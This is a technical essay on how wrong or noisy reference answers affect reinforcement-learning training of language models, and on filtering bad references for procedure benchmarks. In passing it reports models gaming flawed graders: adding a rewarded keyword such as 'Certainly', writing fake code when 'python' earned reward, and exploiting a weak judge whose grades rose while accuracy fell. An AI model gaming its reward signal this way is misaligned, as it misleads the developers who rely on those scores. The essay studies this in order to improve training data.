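The turkey example shows which candidate a wrong reference would favour, but not how much worse a model becomes after training on many such references. Nobody seems to have measured this for procedures, though researchers have trained models on wrong references in mathematics, SQL and programming and tested the results. In one early finding, wrong answers seemed to improve models almost as much as right ones did.

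### Large gains from wrong answers

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, with five rewards. For one reward, they took the model's most common answer to each training question and kept only the questions where that answer was wrong. A rollout earned 1 if its answer matched the wrong answer and 0 otherwise. They then tested the model on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems on which it had scored 49.4% before training.

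| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The model's most common answer, right or wrong | 27.1 points |
| The model's most common answer, where it was wrong | 24.1 points |
| A coin toss | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 points |

The model can't have learned mathematics from random rewards, so some of these gains must have another cause. The gains also depended on the model. Two OLMo models improved clearly only with correct answers, and Llama models mostly gained little or got worse with wrong ones. On AIME 2025, a competition with problems newer than the models' training data, even Qwen did clearly better with correct answers than with the other rewards, which changed its score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

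Shao and colleagues suggest that training brought out a behavior the model already had. Before training, about 65% of its solutions included Python code, which it couldn't run. Those solutions were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with any of the spurious rewards raised the share with code to about 90% or more. But the increase in code can't be the whole explanation. If every solution had included code and been right 60.9% of the time, the score would have risen by only 11.5 points, less than half the gain from rewarding wrong answers.

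Other explanations are still in dispute. The later conference version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gains from random rewards to clipping, which limits how far one update can change the model and can amplify behaviour the model already favours. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues instead that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's answers are. Memory may also play a part. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B saw the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and reproduced the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes such unreliable results to data contamination, meaning that the model's training text included test problems. But the effect isn't unique to Qwen, since *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that spurious rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of task.

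A gain over the untrained model is therefore weak evidence that wrong references are harmless. A comparison with a model trained on correct references is more informative.

### "Wrong" answers that were right

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* is a reply to this work. Zhu and Kang inspected 20 random examples from Shao and colleagues' wrong-answer dataset and found that eight of the answers were right. Some questions had several valid answers, but the dataset listed only one. In other cases, the checking program failed to recognize the same answer in a different form. After a fuller check, they removed 16.4% of the data, which left 12,769 problems.

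They then trained the same model on the remaining wrong answers. It ended 9.0 points below clean training on MATH-500, 10.0 below on AIME and 8.5 below on AMC, another competition. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting an answer in the box.

Zhu and Kang attribute the earlier result mainly to the correct answers in the data, which seems too strong. On MATH-500, the model trained on the original wrong answers had scored 5 points below the one trained on correct answers, so the clean-up widened the gap by about 4 points, if the two set-ups are comparable. The model's score before training probably explains more of the difference between the papers. Shao and colleagues found that this score depended heavily on the prompt. In Zhu and Kang's tests, the untrained model did about as well on MATH-500 as the model trained on wrong answers when each had one attempt, so training on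 wrong answers produced little gain.

When the models had several attempts per problem, the one trained on wrong answers scored up to 6.1 points below the untrained one, which means it could no longer solve some problems even occasionally.

The model trained on wrong answers earned 149% more reward on average than the model trained on correct answers. The wrong answers were its own common mistakes, so it could easily repeat them. Its responses became shorter and less varied, averaging 932 tokens on AIME, compared with 1,343 with clean data. The equivalent for a procedure is a reference that contains a mistake the model already tends to make, such as thawing a turkey on the counter.

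Random answers did much worse. Zhu and Kang gave each question a random whole number from 1 to 1,000 as its answer, and the model ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below its untrained score. Unlike the coin toss, a fixed random number rewards the same answer every time, and occasionally one wild guess out of sixteen will match it. That guess gets an advantage of about +3.9, while any correct rollouts in the group get a negative one. This may be how the model learned to guess, though the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

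### Smaller shares of wrong answers, and attempted remedies

A mined collection is unlikely to be entirely wrong, so the results for smaller shares of wrong answers are more relevant. With 10% wrong answers, average accuracy was 1.5 points lower than with clean training, and the drop grew steadily to 9.8 points at 100%. Zhu and Kang conclude that no level is safe. The steady trend supports this conclusion, but the drop at 10% could be due to chance, because a score of 75% on MATH-500 has a standard error of about 1.9 points.

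They also tried five modified versions of GRPO on data with 50% wrong answers:

- Dr. GRPO removes the division by the group's spread and a bias related to length.
- TIS corrects for differences between the model that writes the rollouts and the one in training.
- DAPO skips groups with identical rewards and loosens one side of the clipping.
- SAPO adapts the clipping to the advantages.
- PGFC is the forward correction of Cai and colleagues, here with the true error rate.

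None of these methods beat ordinary GRPO by more than 2 points on every benchmark, and all ended 3.1 to 7.3 points below clean training. This is to be expected, because none of them identifies which references are wrong, and even PGFC uses only the number of wrong references.

*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* had more success by changing the references during training. Early in training, the model answers correctly more often even on questions with wrong references, because what it learns from questions with correct references carries over. The method therefore tracks the model's most common answer to each question. If that answer becomes steadily more common and stays the same over successive passes, it replaces the reference.

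The researchers tested this on 800 mathematics problems, replacing some answers with strings the model was unlikely ever to write. After training, the model's average score was 44.5% with 10% of answers replaced and 36.1% with 50% replaced, compared with 24.8% before training. The new method raised the score with 50% replaced to 44.9%. So references that no rollout can match still lower the score, at least in a small dataset, because they leave the model with fewer problems to learn from.

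The remedy would be hard to apply to procedures. Two ten-step procedures rarely match word for word, so someone would have to define when they count as the same answer. And if most rollouts contain the same mistake, such as thawing a turkey on the counter, the method would replace a correct reference with that mistake.

### Six hundred SQL questions corrected by hand

The wrong answers so far were artificial. Zhu and Kang ran a test with real errors, using a random sample of 600 questions from the training set of BIRD, the SQL benchmark in which auditors found errors in about half of one test set. One researcher proposed a correction for each faulty item and a second checked it, and they repeated this until the correction passed. Another researcher helped settle the two disagreements. They corrected 372 items, or 62%.

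They trained five open models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on each version of the set. A query earned 1 if its result matched the gold query's result and 0 if it didn't, while an answer without the required tags earned −1. Each model made ten passes through the questions, with 16 rollouts per question. They tested the models on BIRD Mini-Dev with the Arcwise team's 161 corrections, which two of the researchers had inspected and accepted.

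All five models did 5.7 to 12.1 points worse after training on the original set. PGFC didn't reliably help, even with the error rate set to 62%. Models trained with it on the original set scored 5.1 to 16.3 points lower than with clean training, and GPT-OSS-120B did worse with PGFC than with no correction.

This experiment is the most relevant to mined references because annotators made the errors by accident and the same errors returned on every pass. The size of the effect is less certain because the researchers don't separate corrections to the questions from corrections to the gold queries, and a clearer question can help a model by itself. The corrected data file's name also suggests that it holds 588 questions instead of 600, though a difference of 12 could hardly explain the gap.

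The test also contained errors. Jin and colleagues later counted 102 faulty examples in Mini-Dev that Arcwise had not reported. These remaining errors probably favoured models trained on the original annotations, since those models are more likely to share the annotators' habits. If so, the true gap is larger than the reported one.

### Grades flipped at random

Plesner and colleagues got a more reassuring result with short Python problems. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 problems from the MBPP dataset, each with three tests, and rewarded each rollout by the share of tests it passed. Each time a problem came up, they decided at random, with a chosen probability, whether to invert every test result for its group of 16 rollouts. They evaluated the model on 90 other problems using the true test results.

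The scores below are averages over two late evaluations, from three to six runs per setting.

| Share of groups inverted | Score | Difference from clean training (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | |
| 5% | 88.2% | −0.8 (−4.3 to +2.7) |
| 10% | 88.4% | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
| 20% | 88.4% | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 30% | 87.0% | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 40% | 80.6% | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |
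| 50% | 35.5% | −53.5 (too variable for a useful interval) |

Up to 20%, the average loss was under 1 point, but the intervals are wide enough to include a loss of 3 or 4 points. They also leave out the uncertainty from using only 90 problems. The sharp fall above 30% fits the earlier result that the expected signal is multiplied by 1 − 2p, which leaves only a fifth of it at 40%.

A brief check on graduate-level science questions found no loss either. Qwen3 8B reached 60.0% with clean rewards and 60.3% with 30% of groups inverted, but each figure is the best score from a single run.

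The pattern of the errors mattered as well as their rate. In the next comparison, 10% of the test results were wrong in every noisy setting. The figures are final scores.

| What the researchers inverted together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean training) | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| All results for a group | 88.3% | 89.5% |
| One test, for every rollout in the group | 88.1% | 86.9% |
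| All tests, for one rollout | 86.3% | 83.5% |
| Each result separately | 85.2% | 86.4% |

Errors in single rollouts did more harm than errors that affected a whole group, perhaps because they change the ranking within a group. Most of these figures come from one or two runs, so the exact differences are unreliable.

The second noisy setting most resembles a bad reference, because one faulty test applies to all the rollouts in a group, just as one faulty reference step does. But the faulty test affects only a third of the reward, whereas a single critical failure in How2Everything removes the judge's entire point.

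Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language models that read the code and predicted whether it would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model finished at 86.9%, close to clean training. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 70.4% early in training and then fell to 65.2%, while the judge's grades kept rising. Both judges recognized more than 90% of the correct results, but a pass from the smaller judge was less likely to be right. Each judge was used in only one training run.

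Unlike the artificial flips, a judge's errors depend on the code it reads. These judges ran at a temperature of 0, which makes a model give nearly the same verdict each time for the same input. So the worst result with a real judge came from errors that a model could learn to repeat, and the experiments with random flips left out errors of this kind.

### How far the two studies conflict

The results of *Noisy Data is Destructive* and *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* conflict less than their titles do. At a noise rate of 10%, Zhu and Kang found a loss of 1.5 points, well within the interval that Plesner and colleagues report. At 50%, noise did far more damage in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, where inverted grades left the Python model at 35.5%, below its score before training. The mathematics model in *Noisy Data is Destructive* lost a little over 3 points on MATH-500 when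 half its reference answers were wrong.

The same percentage means different things in the two studies. If a program inverts half the groups at random, every problem gets correct grades half the time and opposite grades otherwise, and these cancel. When half the problems have wrong answers, the others still get correct grades on every pass, and what the model learns from them can carry over to the rest.

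A wrong answer also corrupts fewer grades than a full inversion, because it still correctly fails the rollouts that are wrong in other ways.

Gupta and Joshi reconcile the studies in much the same way, noting that one tested random flips and the other tested wrong labels that follow the model's own mistakes. Their survey also shows that tolerance for flipped rewards can vary greatly between models. Lv and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with rewards flipped for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without flips, while Llama 3.1 8B collapsed with 30% flipped.

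Persistence could still be an important difference, but these two studies can't isolate it because they also used different tasks and kinds of error. A cleaner comparison would train the same model twice with the same kind of error, keeping the errors constant across passes in one run and redrawing them on every pass in the other.

### Errors with a pattern

Two newer studies look more closely at recurring errors. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models to add and subtract decimals, using a grader that made mistakes they had chosen. Failing correct answers mostly slowed learning, even in extreme cases. When the grader rejected every answer in English, a Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved almost as usual.

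False passes were more dangerous. One grader passed any answer that contained the word "Certainly", and the model learned to start with that word while still doing mostly correct arithmetic. It stopped improving early because nearly every answer passed. When the passing word was "python", the model wrote imitation code followed by arbitrary numbers, and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

The initial error rate didn't predict these outcomes. They depended more on how often the model already showed the rewarded behaviour and whether that behaviour went along with correct answers. A popular mistake in many mined references could be harmful on both counts, because models write it often and it makes the procedure worse. The analogy is loose, though, because "python" earned a reward on every question, while a mistake in a reference earns one only for goals where the reference contains it.

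In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied real errors in SWE-Gym, a collection of software bugs in which hidden tests determine the reward, much as they determine the grade in SWE-bench. They had AI agents look for tests that reject correct fixes. To confirm a suspected fault, an agent had to write another reasonable fix and show that the tests rejected it. The agents found such tests in 55% of 2,001 tasks.

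One experiment trained a 9-billion-parameter model on either 512 original tasks or 512 audited tasks of the same difficulty, with three runs each. Models trained on the audited tasks scored 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-bench Pro than those trained on the original tasks. The gap might be larger in a comparison with raw data, because the two sets shared 314 tasks and the original set had already been through some screening.

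Faulty tasks that the model never solved hardly affected its training, because all their rollouts failed. Removing the unsolved tasks therefore brought no gain. About a fifth of the groups whose rollouts differed in reward came from faulty tasks that the model sometimes solved. On those tasks, a fix could be rewarded because it happened to use a name that was required by the tests but missing from the bug report.

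False passes were also common, making up about a quarter of the distinct fixes that passed. But when Zhang and colleagues added tests that caught a quarter of these false passes, the trained model's scores didn't change detectably. This result probably differs from the collapse in the arithmetic experiment because the wrong fixes shared no simple feature, such as a keyword, that the model could learn to produce.

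Models can sometimes recover from training on wrong references. In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026), models first learned to imitate faulty solutions to school mathematics problems and became less accurate. A second stage of training with GRPO, which relied on correct answers, then brought them back almost to the level of models that had imitated sound solutions, even when every solution in the first stage had been faulty.

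### From wrong answers to wrong procedures

The persistent errors in BIRD and SWE-Gym resemble a bad mined reference much more than resampled flips do. However, How2Everything used most training goals at most once, so only errors that many references share would recur there.

In these three experiments, every 10% of faulty references lowered scores by roughly 1 to 2 points. In BIRD, where 62% of the items were faulty, they lowered accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1 points. In mathematics, the loss was 1.5 points when 10% of the references were faulty and 9.8 points when all of them were. In SWE-Gym, faulty tasks made up about a fifth of the informative groups, and replacing them raised the score by about 2.5 points.

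If the same held for procedures and 10% of the references were bad, the models in How2Everything would have lost a point or two, compared with gains of 10 to 13 points on the paper's own benchmark. The benchmark might not show the whole loss, because its references come from the same pipeline as the training references.

The agreement between these figures may be a coincidence, and extending them to procedures is a large step. Zhu and Kang list the lack of open-ended tasks as a limitation, and Plesner and colleagues tested only code and multiple-choice science. In those tasks, a program compares each result with the reference, so errors in the reference directly affect the grade. A judge grading a procedure may accept a difference in one step, which would reduce the loss from wrong references. The loss could also be larger, because the judge makes its own mistakes and a model can learn to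 exploit them, as the models trained without a length reward apparently did.

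## How well filters catch bad references

Removing bad references before training or testing would avoid much of this damage. How much a filter helps depends on how many references are bad, how many of those it removes, and how many good ones it also removes.

Suppose a developer has mined 1,000 references and 15% of them are bad. A filter removes 80% of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones. That leaves 30 of the 150 bad references and 765 of the 850 good ones, so 3.8% of the remaining 795 are bad. In general, the share of bad references after filtering is

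e(1 − c) / [e(1 − c) + (1 − e)(1 − w)]

where e is the share that was bad beforehand, c is the share of bad references removed (the catch rate) and w is the share of good references removed (the wrongful removal rate).

| Bad beforehand | Catch rate | Wrongful removal rate | Bad afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 80% | 10% | 3.8% |
| 15% | 50% | 10% | 8.9% |
| 15% | 95% | 10% | 1.0% |
| 15% | 80% | 0% | 3.4% |
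| 15% | 80% | 50% | 6.6% |
| 5% | 80% | 10% | 1.2% |
| 30% | 80% | 10% | 8.7% |

Removing good references by mistake wastes data and slightly raises the share of bad ones among those that remain. If w equals c, the filter does no better than deleting references at random.

### Why an acceptance rate is not an error rate

The filter in the example accepts 79.5% of the references, although 85% are good. An acceptance rate mixes the quality of the references with the mistakes of the checker. If the checker rejects a share r, the share of bad references is

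e = (r − w) / (c − w)

GPT-4.1 rejected 3.4% of the references in How2Bench. If it catches 80% of bad references and wrongly rejects 1% of good ones, about 3.0% of the references it checked were bad. If it catches only 20% and still wrongly rejects 1% of good ones, about 12.6% were bad. If every reference it rejected was good and it missed no bad ones, none were bad. Chang and colleagues measured neither the share of bad references it catches (c) nor the share of good ones it wrongly rejects (w), so the 96.6% acceptance rate fits all three cases.

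The same caution applies to large automated audits. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, and it flagged major faults in 25.7% of them. They also compared an agent's findings with 21 faults that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had fixed independently. The agent found 14 of the 21, and 14 of its 24 findings on those tasks matched a fix. Since such an agent can miss real faults and raise doubtful ones, the 25.7% figure could be too high or too low.

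### A single model as the filter

Shao, Ling and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test on procedures in *BioPRM*. They collected laboratory protocols of up to seven steps and used language models to create faulty versions, such as ones with an unsuitable material or a step whose starting conditions were missing. The checkers saw the question and the protocol but no reference. The last column of the table applies the checkers' rates to a collection in which 15% of the entries are bad.

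| Checker | Faulty protocols caught | Sound protocols rejected | Bad afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-luna | 75% | 43% | 7.1% |
| Claude-sonnet-5 | 76% | 50% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3.8-flash-next | 51% | 10% | 8.8% |
| BioPRM | 80% | 9% | 3.8% |

GPT-6-luna and Qwen3.8-flash-next would leave similar shares of bad protocols, but GPT-6-luna would discard four times as many good ones. BioPRM, an 8-billion-parameter model that the researchers trained on 22,423 labeled protocols, did better than both. It had an advantage because its training errors were made in the same way as those in the test. The researchers list natural errors as future work.

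BioPRM was weakest on steps that depend on something no earlier step has provided, finding and correctly classifying only 49% of them. This type of error is the closest equivalent to a missing step in a mined procedure.

The rates for the general models are rough. They are consistent with samples of 192 to 265 protocols, although the paper describes a single test set of 2,649. The researchers also accepted the SciRecipe protocols as sound without a new manual review, so some of the protocols counted as false alarms may have real faults.

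### Agreement among models

*Let's Verify Math Questions Step by Step* (Shen, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested filters on 2,147 mathematics questions, 848 of which experts had marked as flawed. Some of the flawed questions contained contradictions and others lacked information needed for the answer, much like procedures with contradictory or missing steps.

The MathQ-Verify method has a model run separate checks for stray instructions, language errors, impossible conditions, contradictions and missing information. DeepSeek-R1 caught about 70% of the flawed questions when it judged each question in one go. With the separate checks, it caught 84% and still kept 69% of the valid questions.

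The researchers then combined several models.

| Rule for keeping a question | Flawed questions caught | Valid questions removed | Bad afterwards, from 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 accepts | 84% | 31% | 4.0% |
| At least two of three models accept | 81% | 24% | 4.1% |
| Both of two models accept | 89% | 37% | 3.1% |
| All five models accept | 94% | 49% | 2.2% |

Stricter rules leave a cleaner set, but requiring all five models to accept a question removes half the valid ones. The rates might differ on an ordinary collection, because the researchers used another model to select more flawed questions for the test.

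DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the second model in the two-model rule, often missed the same flaws. Gemini accepted 20% of all the flawed questions. If the two models' mistakes were independent, it would have accepted about 27 of the 137 flawed questions that DeepSeek-R1 let through, but it accepted 95. Some flaws are probably hard for any model to detect.

In the opening example, 30 bad references survived the filter. A second, independent filter with the same catch rate would leave 6. If the second filter overlapped with the first as much as Gemini did with DeepSeek-R1, about 21 would remain, and if it missed exactly the same references, all 30 would. How2Mine is at risk of something close to this last case, because GPT-4.1 extracts, filters, rewrites and validates its procedures. In *RLAR*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 a similar combination of roles. It supplied missing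 references, ran the reward system and was the main judge of the results, so an error in a conversation task could pass from the reference to the final score.

### Running the reference

Filtering by execution doesn't depend on a model's judgment. In *Lean Refactor*, Lu, Kong and colleagues (2026) collected pairs of long and short proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof. They kept a pair only if both proofs passed the check.

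Running a proof in Lean is about as reliable as a filter can be at catching invalid proofs, but it can reject sound ones if the software has changed. Of 194 competition proofs that worked with one version of Lean's mathematical library, only 140 still passed with the latest release tested. An execution filter using that release would have removed 28% of the proofs, even though the mathematics was the same. Terminal scripts have a similar problem, and descriptive procedures can't be run at all.

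### Experts, and models followed by experts

Expert review is the usual standard for measuring other filters, so its own catch rate is rarely known. For *BioPlanner* (2023), a laboratory scientist read 100 machine-written versions of protocols line by line. Fifty-nine needed no changes, 24 needed changes in one to three lines, and 17 needed more. The most common error was a number without a unit, which wouldn't usually stop a competent scientist, but missing details were more serious.

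Experts miss faults too. Wang and colleagues' agent flagged 11 tasks that the maintainers' fixes to Terminal-Bench 2 had not covered. The researchers reviewed the seven with major faults by hand and confirmed 8 of the agent's 11 findings. They argue that experts overlook gaps in their own tasks because experts take the missing context for granted. An electrician, for example, might read instructions for replacing a switch and not notice that they leave out turning off the power.

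Cost is the other limit. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LabCompiler*, paid reviewers with doctorates $5 per protocol checked. At that price, checking all 7,000 references in How2Bench would cost $35,000, about six times what Chang and colleagues spent on the entire mining run. Checking a random 300 would cost $1,500.

It is cheaper to have a model screen everything and people review what it flags. In the BIRD audit, the AI agent caught 86% of the errors that another team had reported, and human review removed 46 false alarms. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) argues that such a screen should aim to miss as few faults as possible, because reviewers can dismiss false alarms but will never see the faults it doesn't flag.

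To address that gap, people can also check a sample of what the model approved. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Legal Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, did this for questions about compensation in Chinese civil cases. GPT-4o extracted the questions from legal documents and screened them for missing information. Three reviewers with legal training then read the flagged questions and a small share of the approved ones. Finally, the researchers drew 50 questions from each of three datasets and would recheck the full dataset if they found a single error.

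There are no reported catch rates, but we can calculate how strict the final audit is. If 5% of the questions in a dataset were wrong, it would pass an audit of 50 questions about 8% of the time. If 1% were wrong, it would pass about 61% of the time, so the audit reliably detects only badly flawed datasets.

### The re-verification pipeline of Zhu and Kang

Zhu and Kang combined models, a program and human review to remove any correct answers from the dataset of wrong answers in *Spurious Rewards*. Filtering usually aims to remove the wrong answers instead.

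1. GPT-5 Pro received each problem with its official answer and listed all the valid answers. The official answer turned out to be incomplete for 9.0% of the dataset.
2. A program called math-verify compared each supposedly wrong answer with the whole list.
3. GPT-5 checked the answers that had matched nothing, in case the program had missed the same answer in another format.
4. The researchers inspected 100 random examples by hand. When they found that GPT-5 had made a mistake, they added that kind of mistake to its prompt, ran the third step again and drew a new sample. They made two rounds of such refinements.

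The last sample of 100 contained no errors, so the researchers could conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate was no higher than about 3%. If a share p of the results is wrong, the chance of drawing 100 correct ones is (1 − p)^100, which is about 5% when p is 3%. At that limit, there could still be about 380 errors among the 12,769 problems they kept. To lower the limit to 1%, they would have needed about 300 examples without an error.

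The calculation assumes that reviewers notice every error in the sample. If they notice only half, the limit rises to about 6%. This assumption matters more for procedures, where a reviewer may not know the law on co-owned apartments, than for mathematics when reviewers have a list of valid answers.

The pipeline removed 16.4% of the dataset, but the researchers' first random sample of 20 included at least eight right answers. If 16.4% were the true share of right answers, a sample would include that many only about 1% of the time. The first sample may have been unlucky, or the pipeline may have missed some right answers that the reviewers also missed.

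The pipeline is well designed because most of the mistakes GPT-5 Pro could make are harmless. If it lists a wrong answer as valid, the researchers only lose a usable example. A developer with plenty of mined references can likewise remove any reference that any check puts in doubt. The pipeline's second step has no equivalent for procedures, because a program can't compare them in this way.

### Discarding or repairing

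A developer can discard a reference that fails a check or try to repair it. Lu and colleagues had a language model write reusable strategies for shortening proofs, and a judge checked whether each strategy was correct and its description consistent. They discarded the strategies that failed rather than repairing them because, in preliminary experiments, repairs often introduced subtler errors that affected later stages. They give no figures for this.

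Li, Zhou and colleagues measured repair by introducing one error into each of 2,000 laboratory protocols and asking models to find and correct it. A full repair scored 2, a partial repair 1 and a failure 0, and they converted the average to a scale of 0 to 100. When the error was a deleted step, GPT-5.6 Sol named the right type of error in 79.6% of protocols but scored only 39.0 for repair. Vague instructions were even harder to repair, because nothing in "add an appropriate amount of buffer" shows that the original amount was 500 microlitres.

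In a smaller test on 400 protocols, having the system repeatedly check its repair and try again raised the score from 40.9 for a single attempt to 47.0. The gain was 10.4 points for contradictions between steps but only 1.7 for deleted steps. When the evidence doesn't settle an ambiguity, the system leaves it for a person to resolve, which seems wise. But every protocol in the test contained an error, so the scores don't measure how often the system would damage a sound one.

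That risk matters because filters also reject good references. In the opening example, the filter removes 120 bad references and 85 good ones. Suppose the developer repairs all 205 instead of discarding them, and the repairs fix half of the bad ones but spoil 10% of the good ones. Nearly 10% of the 1,000 references would then be bad, compared with 3.8% of those left after discarding. Running the repaired references through the filter again would reduce this to 4.7% if the filter worked as well as before, but it would probably work less well if repairs tend to leave subtler errors.

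Repairing faulty items makes more sense than discarding them when items are scarce and people do the repairs. If Zhu and Kang had discarded the faulty SQL questions instead of correcting them, they would have had only 228 left. How2Mine can draw on hundreds of thousands of web pages, so replacing a doubtful procedure usually takes less work than fixing it.

### Unusual procedures that work

A filter may also discard unusual methods more often than ordinary ones, which is a less visible problem. For example, a turkey can be roasted from frozen if it cooks for much longer, but a model checking for missing critical actions might reject that recipe because it leaves out thawing.

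A low average rate of wrongful removal can hide a much higher rate for unusual methods. Suppose 50 of the 850 good references describe unusual methods, and the filter wrongly removes 60% of those but only 7% of the rest. The overall rate is still about 10%. A test built from the remaining references would favour models that stick to familiar methods, and requiring several models to agree could make this worse.

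Shen and colleagues compared the questions that MathQ-Verify kept with those that experts considered valid, and found only minor shifts in topic and difficulty. This is reassuring about the broad mix of questions, but a filter could remove every recipe for a frozen turkey and still keep the same share of cooking questions. To measure such losses, experts would have to review a random sample of rejected references and note which ones used an unusual but workable method.

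### Several references per goal

Storing several references for each goal could preserve unusual methods and reduce false fails. In Zhu and Kang's dataset, 9.0% of problems have incomplete answers, which is evidence that a single reference can be too narrow even in mathematics.

The benefit of having several references per goal depends on how the judge uses them. Suppose 3.8% of references are bad, each goal has three, and their errors are independent. If a candidate can pass by satisfying any one reference, about 11% of goals will have at least one bad reference that might let an unsound candidate through. If the judge follows the majority, only about 0.4% of goals will have two or more bad references. But a majority vote would also tend to fail the frozen turkey procedure, and real web pages often share errors, so the independence assumption may not hold.

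### Letting the judge report a faulty reference

A judge could also be allowed to report that the reference is wrong. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) tested something close to this. OpenAI's o1 model received a question, the official answer and several models' responses, and could declare the question invalid and explain why. Experts then reviewed its verdicts. On the first 100 questions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, its precision was 98%, meaning that nearly all the questions it called invalid were invalid. Precision doesn't measure how many invalid questions it missed.

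Procedures are likely to produce many more false alarms. A judge with GPT-6-luna's rates on laboratory protocols would flag nearly half of a collection in which 15% of the references were bad, and only about 24% of those it flagged would be bad. In a collection of 7,000 references, people would have more than 3,300 flagged references to review.

Patterns in the scores could help decide which reports to read first. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together, so a question that strong models fail and weak ones pass stands out. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) applied the method to 114 models on seven preference and multiple-choice benchmarks. Of the items it flagged, 81% were mislabeled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others, and precision reached 95% among the top 200.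 The same method could work on How2Bench scores, but it would miss a reference that repeats a mistake most models share.

The models' answers may also reveal what a reference lacks. Wang and colleagues found more faults when their agent read records of earlier attempts as well as the task itself. If eight models' procedures for replacing a light switch each independently include turning off the power first, and the reference omits that step, the omission is much easier to notice than it would be from the reference alone.
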